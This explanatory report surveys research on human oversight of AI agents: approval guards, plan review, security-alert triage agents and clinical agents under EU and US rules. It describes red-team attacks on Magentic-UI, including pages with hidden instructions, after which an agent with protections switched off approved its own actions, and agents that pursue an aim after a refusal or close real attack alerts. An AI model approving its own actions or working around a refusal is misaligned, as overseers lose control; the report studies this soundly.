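- **Pausing:** The user can stop the run at any time, give new instructions or take over the agent's browser.
- **Action guards:** The developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The first kind needs the user's approval and the last runs automatically. For the middle kind, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask.

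Mozannar and colleagues tested how much a user's help improves Magentic-UI's answers to 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. A language model played the user. Magentic-UI answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had extra information about each task. It asked for help in only 10% of the tasks. But the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks, when Magentic-UI had none, so some of the gain may come from the user's answers. The experiment also doesn't show whether real people would notice a bad plan.

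Twelve people then tried the system for an hour each. They often edited plans to add their own preferences, and many preferred to let tasks run in the background. Half of the participants thought approval for adding an item to a shopping basket was unnecessary, though several wanted it for payments. One noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial site, but decided to trust it.

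Mozannar and colleagues also tried 24 attacks on the agent, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions. None succeeded under the default settings. When the researchers switched off the protections, they could get the agent to log into its own control page and approve its own actions. Approval prompts therefore depend on the harness preventing the agent from approving its own actions.

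### Whether people can tell a good plan from a bad one

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review with 248 participants and an agent built on OpenAI's early GPT-3.5 model. Each participant supervised six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. The plans were flawed for the three high-risk tasks and correct for the three low-risk ones. In two of the four conditions, participants could edit the plan before the agent began, and in two they could check and correct each action during the run.

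| Could edit the plan | Could correct actions | Participants | Trust matched the plan's quality | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 63 | 51% | 54% |
| No | Yes | 64 | 50% | 53% |
| Yes | No | 61 | 50% | 47% |
| Yes | Yes | 60 | 50% | 56% |

The fourth column shows how often participants trusted a high-quality plan or distrusted a flawed one. This rate hardly varied, and the overall differences in correct outcomes were not statistically significant. Where participants could not edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed plan, and between 81% and 97% trusted each correct one. Both flawed and correct plans looked plausible because they were orderly and covered most of what the task required.

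The agent usually completed the credit card task correctly despite its imperfect plan, so trusting that plan was not a serious mistake. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step. Nobody got the right result without editing the plan, and only 10–13% did with editing. In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and editing it lowered the share of correct outcomes from 89–95% to 75–82%.

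Checking actions during the run helped most in the travel task, where the plan was correct but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants succeeded in 22–23% of cases when they could correct the agent's actions, and in 3–6% when they couldn't. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but their wrong plans may look more convincing, and the study gives little reason to expect people to notice.

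### Why an approved plan can still fail

In He and colleagues' study, 235 of 717 tasks with a high-quality plan still ended in the wrong result. In nearly half of these failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but gave it the wrong details. Plan review can miss such errors, because a person who approves "book a morning flight" has not checked the date the agent later enters. In almost all the other failures, the agent did not produce a valid action.

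Agents also change their plans during a run. Magentic-UI asks for approval when the Orchestrator writes a new plan. But the agents under it can take several actions within one step, and can replan after an error, without returning to the Orchestrator. Mozannar and colleagues often saw agents do more in a step than its description suggested. If the hospital's analyst had approved "make the account safe", an agent might have ended the suspicious session, run into an error and locked the account, all within that step.

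The opposite failure is to keep following the plan after the facts have changed. The eleven colleagues appeared only at step 4, so neither the agent nor an analyst could have known about them when the agent wrote its plan at step 2. A harness could require new approval whenever the agent's aim changes, as well as for each irreversible action. Neither rule would catch an agent that ignores new evidence and keeps the same aim, unless the approval prompt for the lock also showed that evidence.

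An agent may also keep pursuing the same aim after a person refuses one of its actions. If the analyst refuses the lock, an agent that is trying to contain the account may reset the password instead, which would still stop the pharmacist from working. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Four of Magentic-UI's twelve participants likewise wanted an option besides yes and no. With such an option, the hospital analyst could tell the agent to find out who uses the address before doing anything else to the account.

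## AI agents that triage alerts in security operations centres

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. Detection software raises an alert whenever activity matches a suspicious pattern. Analysts triage each alert by looking up the surrounding events, then either closing it or escalating it to more experienced colleagues. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed intrusions. At ten minutes each, 10,000 alerts would keep more than 200 analysts busy for an eight-hour shift.

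An agent can look up the events, write a report and give a verdict. If it has permission, it can also close the alert, or contain the suspected attack by disconnecting a machine from the network or locking an account, as the hypothetical hospital agent did.

### Microsoft's triage agent

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, also known as the Phishing Triage Agent, handles emails that employees report as suspicious. Support for some alerts about user accounts and cloud systems is in preview. When a new alert arrives, the agent assigns it to itself and tags the incident so that analysts can find it. If the agent considers the alert malicious after examining the evidence, it marks the alert as a true positive and leaves the incident open for an analyst. If it considers the alert a false alarm, it marks the alert as a false positive and closes it.

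For each alert, an analyst can open a card with the verdict and the main evidence, a list of the steps the agent took, and a diagram of its path to the decision. An analyst who disagrees can change the classification and write down why. For email alerts, the analyst can also turn that explanation into a lesson for similar cases, after previewing how the agent interprets it. An administrator can later withdraw the lesson.

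All these corrections come after the verdict has taken effect. This matters little when the agent labels an alert a true positive, because the incident stays open and an analyst still has to decide what to do about it. But the agent closes the alerts it labels false positives, and Microsoft describes no approval step before it does so. An analyst then has to go back and look for mistakes without any sign that there are any. The agent's performance page shows daily activity, average time per alert and use of computing capacity, but an analyst couldn't tell from these figures that the agent had closed an alert about a real attack.

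### Wrongly closed alerts and wrong containment

When the hospital's agent locked the pharmacist's account, orders for the wards were delayed. Somebody would have called the help desk within minutes, prompting a review. The reviewers would already know about the mistake and would need the trace only to explain it.

Now suppose that a thief really had stolen the password, and the agent closed the alert because it took the sign-in for ordinary remote access. The pharmacist and the thief can both keep using the account, and the closed alert looks like thousands of correctly closed ones. Until the thief does something conspicuous, the agent's written reason may be the only thing that could expose the error. It therefore has to include what the agent searched for, what it found, and which fact makes the activity harmless. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), a study of reports from security centres,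 describes a closure that nobody could check. The report called the alert a false positive on grounds such as "this poses no issue", without explaining how the affected systems were used.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres at 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. False alarms dominate conventional work in these centres, but the interviewees worried more about missed attacks as they handed more decisions to language models.

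Agents, however, don't investigate more carefully before closing an alert than before escalating one. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them caused by an attack, to five common agent designs, all running on GPT-4.1. Four of the five found fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one. The best design closed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst closed 70.2%.

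Empty searches caused many of the errors. One design, which chooses each search after seeing the last result, closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong address or the wrong hour. Asking agents to review their own verdicts introduced more errors than it fixed. In one design, the review corrected 16 decisions and changed 79 from right to wrong, and in another it corrected 25 and changed 132 from right to wrong.

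Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which requires more evidence to close an alert than the other designs did. One agent proposes a verdict and cites its evidence. A second challenges the verdict without seeing the first one's private reasoning. A third makes the decision or sends the case back for a specific missing fact. AIDA can close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity is harmless or has completed a sufficiently thorough search. It closed 3.1% of the attack alerts, and about 218 of its roughly 230 escalations were real attacks. But the team designed AIDA after studying errors on these same alerts, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules about failed web requests, so AIDA may do worse on other kinds of attack.

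*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) also divides the work among several agents. One agent decides what kind of investigation an alert needs, others query the logs and user records, and a final agent writes a report that links its claims to the evidence. If any line of investigation warrants escalation, the whole alert goes to an analyst. Compared with a single agent using the same tools, CORTEX raised the F1 score for alerts that needed action from 0.66 to 0.78. (F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of alarms that are correct.) The false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, but the median time per alert rose from 45 to 152 seconds.

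CORTEX's reports would help an auditor trace a bad decision. But it labels alerts with insufficient evidence "Undetermined", which is one of its categories for alerts that need no action. These unresolved alerts therefore end up among the harmless ones, where an analyst is less likely to read the report. The main results also don't include the share of real attacks that the system dismissed.

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four language models as defenders of a simulated network, in 40 episodes each. The models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they also took at least one wrong containment action in 45% to 82.5% of episodes. No model checked trusted evidence about the target before more than 54% of its containment actions. The scoring deducts points for wrong containment but not for failing to contain an attack. Barnes leaves that penalty for a later stage of training,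 so a model trained on these scores would first learn to avoid wrong containment.

The agents seem too hesitant in one experiment and too hasty in the other, but the tasks differ. Every OpenSec episode contained a real attack, and the instructions listed each containment tool with an example of its use. Most of the alerts in Tsegai and colleagues' test were harmless, so closing an alert was usually correct.

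### Whether analysts notice a wrong verdict

A person reviewing the closed alerts could catch some of these errors, but the agent's verdict may influence that person. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works at Microsoft, tested the company's agent with 167 professional analysts. Each analyst sorted 25 reported emails. A control group worked without the agent, while another group saw its verdicts and could open a short written reason for each. The agent had judged all the original emails correctly, so Bono deliberately made some verdicts wrong and attached reasons taken from other emails. Each analyst's set contained one attack labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious.

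| Agent's verdict | Analysts' answers that matched it, with the agent | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrong | 46% | 17% |

The agent's alarms hardly changed analysts' decisions (the differences in the top two rows are not statistically significant), but its reassurances changed them a lot. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found a similar imbalance in language models that audit code, which checked a tool's alarms but trusted its assurances. The paper suggests that readers check an alarm because it tells them what to look for, but take an assurance as a reason to stop looking.

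Judging by the trial's numbers, analysts might catch noticeably more attacks if they also reviewed the emails the agent considers harmless, although Bono concludes that they gain little from this because they mostly agree with the agent. Bono assumes that the agent recognises 80% of malicious emails, close to Microsoft's internal measurements at the time. Analysts who see only the agent's alarms confirm 88% of the correct ones, so the centre catches about 70% of attacks (0.80 × 0.88). If they also read the remaining emails, they would catch 54% of the attacks the agent missed, which adds 11 percentage points (0.20 × 0.54). They would also have much more to read and would raise many false alarms, because the same analysts flagged 14% of the emails that the agent had correctly called harmless.

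*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports a 14-month field study in a university's security centre, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. The researchers built an agent that could search the centre's systems and draft reports but couldn't change anything. Six other analysts used it on 108 alerts. They reused at least part of its text in 91% of cases but kept its verdict in 67%, so they were clearly reading the drafts.

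Nearly all the analysts' changes made the alert look less serious. The published counts imply that the analysts accepted all 38 of the agent's "benign" verdicts and downgraded 8 of its 30 "malicious" ones. They deleted a recommended action 34 times and never added one. Many of these changes were probably right. For instance, the agent was unsure about 15 alerts involving a tunnelling service that students at the university commonly use. But nobody independently checked the final verdicts. In 26 cases the analysts also removed the agent's stated uncertainty from the report, so a later reader would think the alert was closed with more confidence than the investigation supported.

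### Reasons that analysts can check

Bono's trial doesn't show whether the written reasons helped or misled, because the analysts who could open them also saw the verdicts. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested styles of explanation on 12 analysts and 12 graduate students. They classified 65% of alerts correctly when they saw only the model's confidence, 71% with a written reason, 78% with an account of what would have changed the verdict, and 82% with both confidence and a written reason. Novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically. The experiment had no condition without an explanation, so it can't show how much explanations help compared with having none.

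In Banstola and colleagues' study, analysts cared most about being able to check the evidence. At first the agent reported its search results as text, and analysts used it on three alerts in more than four weeks. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages the agent had consulted. Use rose to almost half of the centre's alerts in the final four weeks, although a new report layout and other changes may have contributed. The harness takes the screenshots, so the model can't invent them, but it did once invent a suspicious web address in its text. The analyst found out only by asking where the address came from.

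Analysts have also used language models without asking them for verdicts on alerts. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire put to GPT-4 over ten months. The main uses were understanding or writing computer commands (31% of the questions) and writing and editing text (22%), according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, says the analysts preferred evidence and context to support their own decisions. GPT-4 had no access to the company's systems, so it could not have investigated an alert itself, and the study does not show whether analysts would notice an agent's mistake.

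None of these studies measures how often a working centre's agent closes alerts about real attacks, or how many of those closures a reviewer later finds. Microsoft's internal figure comes closest, but it covers only reported emails. A direct test would give analysts the same verdicts with and without the agent's reasoning, on real alerts whose cause investigators had established separately. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes a triage experiment with 40 participants but leaves it for future work. CSIRO plans a follow-up with two years of data, again on analysts' use of ChatGPT.

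### The argument from machine speed

Some defenders argue that agents must act without waiting for people because attackers now use AI too. Barnes cites an experiment in which agents wrote more than 40 working exploits, programs that use software flaws to attack, for about $30 to $50 of computing. One analyst whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed considered a late response riskier than a mistaken one: "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal", because an administrator can unlock it the next day. Another thought automated responses too risky. Security chiefs said the number of alerts made automation essential. One chief already used a language model on "impossible traveller" alerts, in which an account signs in from two distant places too quickly for one person to have travelled between them. The hospital's alert was similar, but its wards could not have waited until the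 next day for an administrator to unlock an account.

The argument combines two problems, delay and volume. Delay matters most for containment, since an intruder may reach other machines while an analyst is still reading. For closed alerts the main problem is volume, because an analyst doesn't have to check them within seconds and might still stop the intruder by reading them the same afternoon.

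A common compromise is to require human approval only for containment. This would have protected the pharmacist, but it delays the one action that may be urgent, and nobody reads the agent's closures. Exempting milder steps, such as ending a session, would reduce the delay. A centre could also require the agent to check trusted evidence about a target before acting, which needs no person. In OpenSec, the model that acted earliest, around step 4 of 15, made wrong containments in the most episodes, and the one that waited until about step 11 made them in the fewest.

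The usual proposal for checking closed alerts is to review a sample. Suppose a centre closes 10,000 alerts a week, 10 of them wrongly. A random sample of 200 has an 18% chance of including at least one of the 10. For a 90% chance, analysts would have to read about 2,060 closed alerts, which would take over 340 hours at ten minutes each. They would do better to start with the weakest investigations. In Tsegai and colleagues' test, about a fifth of the closures followed searches that returned nothing, and these closures contained 35% of the missed attacks. Reviewers should also see the evidence before the agent's verdict, because a "harmless" label strongly influenced the analysts in Bono's trial.

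Fast reversal is another answer to the speed argument. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a triage agent that must supply a script for undoing each action it proposes and escalate any decision it is very uncertain about. Such a script could have restored the pharmacist's access quickly, once somebody noticed the problem. Reopening a wrongly closed alert is just as quick, but it doesn't undo what the intruder did in the meantime. A centre could shorten that time by reopening closed alerts automatically when a new alert involves the same account or machine.

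## Clinical agents: the records proposed and the records the law requires

About fifty years before hospitals began trying out language-model agents, medicine had a program that could give its exact reasons on request. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed MYCIN at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise physicians on serious bacterial infections and the choice of antibiotics. Whenever MYCIN asked a question about the patient, the physician could type WHY to see the rule it was working on and the sub-goal that the rule served.

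### How MYCIN answered WHY

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules. One well-known rule has three conditions: the patient has a primary bacteraemia (a type of bloodstream infection), the culture came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism probably entered through the gut. If all three hold, there is suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.7 out of 1, that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

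The program worked backward through such rules, a method called backward chaining:

1. It started with a goal, such as identifying the organism.
2. It looked for rules whose conclusion would help to reach that goal, and took up the *Bacteroides* rule.
3. It turned each condition of the rule into a sub-goal and looked for further rules that could settle it.
4. If no rule could settle a condition, it asked the physician, for instance where the organism had probably entered the body.

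MYCIN kept a running list of its unfinished goals and the rules it was using to reach them. When the user asked WHY, it translated the latest entry into English and showed which conditions it had already established. If the user asked WHY again, it showed the goal one level higher.

MYCIN's explanation was exact because the rule it displayed was the one that had produced the question. Without that rule, MYCIN would not have asked the question at that point. The physician could also read the reason before answering. MYCIN only gave advice, so nothing happened to the patient until the physician acted on it.

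A language model has no such list to print. It computes each word from billions of numbers, and no single number corresponds to a rule about *Bacteroides*. If a physician asks why it recommended a drug, it can only generate more text.

However, MYCIN could not justify its rules. William Clancey, who worked on the project, pointed out in 1983 that one rule advised against giving tetracycline to young children, but the program did not record why. (The drug can permanently stain developing teeth.) A physician who typed WHY learned what had caused the program's behaviour, but had to judge from other knowledge whether the rule was sound. By contrast, recent proposals for clinical AI can show a physician good evidence for a recommendation, but not that the model relied on it.

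### What 29 clinical agents have to show

In *AI agents in clinical practice*, Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026) surveyed the medical agents that companies and researchers have built or announced. They searched four databases of research papers up to October 2025, and added preprints, news reports and company websites because the databases yielded little. To qualify, an agent had to achieve at least one practical goal through "automated, discrete, and auditable steps" that changed a clinical workflow or resource under human oversight.

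The survey sorts the agents into four tiers of evidence. The counts come from its list of 29 systems:

| Tier | Evidence required | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | No peer-reviewed evaluation | 20 |
| E1 | Early tests, live or simulated, with a comparison and at least one measure of the process | 9 |
| E2 | A forward-looking, non-randomised study of the effect on clinical work | 0 |
| E3 | A randomised or similarly strong trial showing outcomes that matter to patients | 0 |

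Even at E1, two of the nine systems rest on observations reported by the vendor or the press. The survey may have missed trials published since October 2025, but nobody had shown that any of these 29 systems benefited patients.

The requirement of auditable steps is also weaker than it seems, because the list describes each agent's functions, platform and evidence but not what its log contains or who can read it. Several entries are based on announcements of products still in development. DeepRare, a system for diagnosing rare diseases, comes closest to having a tested record. It produces a ranked list of possible diagnoses with its reasoning, and clinicians who reviewed 50 difficult cases reached 95.2% agreement on the validity and traceability of its output. A review like this tests the evidence for a diagnosis but doesn't show what led the model to it.

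Xu and colleagues themselves call traceability structurally limited, because decisions passed between the parts of an agent are even harder to follow than those of a single model. They also describe a kind of drift in which an agent gradually checks its work less consistently. An auditor could notice this only by comparing many runs under the same conditions.

### A log for source-verified advice

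In *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, Alu and Oluwadare (2026) propose a record for a system that answers a clinician's question from a curated library of guidelines and studies. They have not built or tested the system. It would retrieve relevant passages, have a language model write an answer from them, and attach a source to each claim. A second model would check that the cited passages support the answer before the clinician sees it.

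Their worked example is a patient in an emergency department with suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinician asks how much fluid to give. The system finds a mean arterial pressure of 60 mmHg in the patient's record, retrieves the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 guidelines, and recommends 30 millilitres of intravenous fluid per kilogram of body weight. The log entry would have eight fields:

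| Field | Content in the sepsis case |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | When the clinician asked |
| `user_id` | Which clinician asked |
| `session_id` | The session the question belongs to |
| `query` | The question about fluids |
| `patient_data_accessed` | The blood pressure, stored only as a hash |
| `retrieved_doc_IDs` | The sepsis guidelines |
| `inference_chain` | The passages used to support each claim, and any intermediate reasoning |
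| `final_output_ID` | An identifier for the answer |

A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if the data change. The hospital would keep the full log in its own storage and put a hash of each entry on a ledger shared by approved institutions. This would expose later alterations but would not show whether the original entry was accurate. Hashing the patient data protects privacy, but an auditor couldn't read a patient's blood pressure from the hash and would need the original medical record.

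Alu and Oluwadare expect an investigator to be able to replay an entry and see exactly what information the system had and how it combined the facts. Recording the information is realistic, because ordinary software can log which passages it gave to the model. Reconstructing how the system combined the facts depends on whether `inference_chain` lists the passages the model actually used, which the checking model cannot verify. The entry has no field for the model's version or for what the clinician did next, so an auditor would have to look elsewhere to learn whether the patient received the fluid.

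The log mainly serves this later auditor. It runs in the background while the clinician sees a short recommendation and its sources, although the proposal also mentions an optional view of the full audit trail. During care, the link to the source is more useful than the log, as an error in the worked example shows. The example labels the fluid advice a "strong" recommendation based on low-quality evidence, but the 2021 guidelines had downgraded it from strong to weak. The log would simply preserve this error, while a clinician who opened the link could find it within a minute.

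### A surgical monitor with four levels of access

A system that answers one question at a time gives the clinician a chance to check each answer. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Autonomous Surgical Continuum Monitoring* (Pylarinou, Gortzis and colleagues, 2026) instead describes six agents that would continuously follow heart and lung patients from before surgery until they are recovering at home. The central agent would read a patient's measurements every 5 to 10 minutes, estimate the risk of deterioration, look up evidence, and decide whether to involve a clinician. This too is only a design, as the paper reports no clinical trial and its scenarios are hypothetical, not recorded from running software.

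In every cycle the agent would write an entry with its identity, its reasoning, the tools it called, the evidence it retrieved, the action it proposed and the outcome of any human review. Nobody could alter an entry afterwards. This record is fuller than the sepsis log, since it covers actions and human decisions as well as advice. Access to it has four tiers:

| Tier | Who | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
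| 1 | Clinical staff | The dashboard only |
| 2 | Clinical governance staff | Full traces, for checking quality |
| 3 | Regulators' auditors | Full traces, on formal request |
| 4 | Technical teams | Traces with patients' identities disguised, for safety analysis |

The nurses and doctors at the bedside therefore have the least access to the agent's reasons, even though they could act on a bad one in time. The designers could have let staff open the trace for their own patients, much as the optional view in the sepsis design would, and still kept the dashboard simple. There are practical reasons to limit what the dashboard shows, since a nurse has no time to read an agent's reasoning every few minutes and a crowded screen could hide an urgent warning.

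When the agent escalates a case, it sends clinical staff a dashboard alert with its reasoning, the evidence and the proposed action. It then waits for a clinician to approve, reject or change the action with a digital signature. The agent must always escalate some decisions, such as discharging a patient. It escalates many others if it rates its own confidence below 0.75 or judges the situation to be new.

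In one scenario, a patient's estimated risk of deteriorating within six hours rises from 0.42 to 0.71 over three cycles. The agent reports a confidence of 0.68, and a clinician receives an alert about three seconds later. If the agent had reported 0.76 on the same evidence, the confidence rule would not have triggered the alert. Fixed limits, such as a risk of at least 0.85 in two consecutive cycles, would still trigger one, but by then the patient could be considerably worse. Pylarinou and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to be overconfident, and want to adjust the threshold using data from 94 patients before any clinical use. Until someone does that, clinicians would mostly see the agent's reasoning when it reports low confidence, and not when it is confident but wrong.

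Another scenario follows a stable patient through 48 cycles over eight hours. (The paper says the cycles are five minutes apart, which would make it four hours.) The agent never escalates, so no person reviews its reasoning, and the paper presents this as a way to avoid tiring staff with alerts. But the paper also requires a clinician's signature every time the agent writes an observation to the patient's record, which it is supposed to do routinely. With ten patients, that rule would mean 480 signatures in eight hours, or one a minute. The hospital would have to choose between no review and so many approvals that staff would soon sign them without reading.

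### The European Union's rules on logs and oversight

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets rules for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Four of its articles cover logs and human oversight. A "provider" is the company that develops or sells the system, and a "deployer" is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
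| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically records events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions for use, give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

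None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for some systems and a year later for others, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under EU safety laws, including medical devices. The regulation's explanatory recitals mention no change to the wording of the four articles.

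The later date would apply to most clinical agents that count as medical devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that AI-enabled devices are high-risk if an outside body must certify them, as it must for the vast majority. Pylarinou and colleagues place their surgical monitor under Annex III instead, which would make its duties apply eight months earlier. But that annex mainly covers uses such as employment, education and access to essential services, and its medical entry concerns emergency patient triage. The invented security agent that locked the pharmacist's account would probably not be high-risk, despite working in a hospital, because the Act does not treat tools used solely for cybersecurity as safety components.

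The rules for devices could still become weaker. The amended Act requires the Commission, the EU's executive, to specify by August 2027 where device law already gives equivalent protection, so that parts of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 need not apply. Those articles include the provider's duties on logs and oversight, but not the hospital's duties under Article 26. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would stop the high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices and require the Commission to write corresponding ones into device law.

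Systems already on the market also get an exemption. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a monitor before the deadline, it can generally keep selling that monitor without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Companies often replace the language models in their products, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether a new language model counts as a significant change.

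Article 12 requires a log of events but does not mention the system's reasons, so a list of tool calls with times might well satisfy it. Technical standards could require more, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The duty to keep logs also covers only logs that the company or hospital controls. If the agent runs on a model whose developer returns only a summary of the reasoning, neither controls the full text.

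Six months is also a short time to keep a log. Anthropic took about seven months to notice the earliest of its agents' intrusions, and a patient may complain much later than that. Other laws can require longer storage, and a hospital that expects disputes would be wise to keep the traces as long as the related medical records.

### The American test of independent review

American law approaches the question through the definition of a medical device. Under a 2016 statute, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate decision-support software as a device if it meets four conditions:

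1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic or measuring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to them.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

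Software that fails a condition is a device, and the FDA may require evidence of safety before the company can sell it.

The agency's guidance, revised in January 2026, explains how software can meet the fourth condition. The developer should describe in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how it reaches its recommendations, and which data and studies support them. The software should also point out missing or unusual information about the patient. The revision relaxed the rules in one respect. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Urgent decisions remain a problem because a clinician may have no time to review anything.

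The sepsis system links its recommendation to a guideline the clinician can read, which is the kind of basis the FDA has in mind. But a patient with suspected sepsis and dangerously low blood pressure needs treatment quickly, so the software would probably still count as a device. The same system would have a much better case for the exemption if it were answering a question about long-term cholesterol treatment.

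The test concerns the basis of a recommendation, which may differ from its cause. A model could choose a drug because the question mentioned it first, then cite a sound guideline in support. The physician could review the guideline, agree with it, and prescribe a suitable drug, so the difference would not harm that patient. But if the next patient's question mentions the wrong drug first, the model could recommend it. Reviewing the earlier case would not have warned the physician that the order in which drugs are mentioned affects the answer.

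The FDA also applies the test to the product's design and intended use. A company can meet the test by making the basis available, but only experiments can show whether physicians then examine it.

### An agent that takes many steps between reviews

Both sets of rules fit a system that gives an answer and waits. In *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026) describe clinical agents as ongoing processes that follow a patient over time, plan tasks and carry them out or propose them. They argue that regulators should not treat such agents like models that make single predictions.

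Suppose that in its third cycle, the surgical monitor attributes a slight drop in a patient's blood pressure to a painkiller, when the cause is internal bleeding. The agent stores its critique of its own reasoning in a memory that later cycles consult, so the painkiller explanation could carry over. The agent then attributes each further small drop to the painkiller too. It remains confident, the risk score stays below the fixed limits, and by cycle 48 nobody has read any of the agent's reasons.

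This run could comply with all four articles of the AI Act. The system logged every event, and the hospital assigned a trained nurse to oversee it. She can override or stop it at any time, but she has no reason to because the dashboard shows a stable patient. Article 14 sets no limit on the number of steps between reviews. It does require oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a regulator could demand more frequent review of an agent that works alone for hours.

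Under American law, the monitor would be a device from the start because it analyses a continuous stream of measurements, so the FDA could ask how it behaves over a whole run. An agent that spends hours reading medical records and guidelines and then makes one recommendation is more likely to pass the independent-review test. Its sources might all be genuine and easy to check, but to find an error like the one about the painkiller, the physician would also have to see the agent's intermediate conclusions and the records it decided not to open. The exemption covers only support for a professional's decision, so it excludes an agent that carries out its own recommendation.

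A manufacturer could close part of the gap in Europe through its instructions for use, which Article 26 obliges the hospital to follow. The instructions might require a nurse to compare the agent's current explanation with the raw measurements every two hours, and whenever the agent has explained several changes in a row the same way. At the first check, the nurse could ask whether a painkiller still accounts for the falling blood pressure. She would need to see the agent's reasoning from the third cycle to do so, but the four-tier design shows that reasoning only to governance staff, auditors and engineers.

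## Physicians reviewing an AI system's work before it reaches the patient

A clinic can hold back an AI system's advice until a physician has approved it. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this arrangement at Google with AMIE, a medical chatbot that interviews patients in writing. Their version, guardrailed AMIE, takes the patient's history and drafts a diagnosis and a plan, but it may not tell the patient what is wrong or what to do. A physician later decides what to tell the patient. The patients were actors playing 60 scripted cases, so the results come from a simulation, not real care.

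### How AMIE and the physician divide the work

Guardrailed AMIE consists of several agents that run on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. A consultation goes through six steps:

1. The dialogue agent asks about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history. Before each reply, it updates a summary of what the patient has said.
2. Once it has enough information for a list of possible diagnoses, it asks questions that help to tell them apart, and revises the list at every turn.
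3. It shows the patient a summary to correct, invites questions, and explains that a physician will receive the conversation.
4. Throughout the interview, a guardrail agent checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice.
5. Another agent writes a note in the four parts physicians are used to: what the patient reports, any measurements, an assessment with the likely diagnoses, and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
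6. The physician opens the "clinician cockpit", which shows the transcript, the note and the message side by side. The physician can edit the note and the message, and then either sends the message or requests a follow-up consultation.

The physician can do the last step hours after the interview, so patients can talk to AMIE when no physician is free.

For comparison, 20 early-career primary care physicians and a group of 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants interviewed actors playing the same cases. They followed the same restriction on advice and wrote their own notes. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed all the cases without knowing who had conducted the interview. Nineteen independent physicians then rated the results.

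| Measure | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Coverage of ten "red flag" items per case | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| Top diagnosis correct, as graded by a language model | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Reviewer sent the message, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68% | 35% | 43% |

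AMIE did best on most measures, but the comparison probably underestimates the clinicians. They had no training in this unusual task, and physicians normally discuss a diagnosis with the patient during the interview. All the researchers were employees of Google's parent company.

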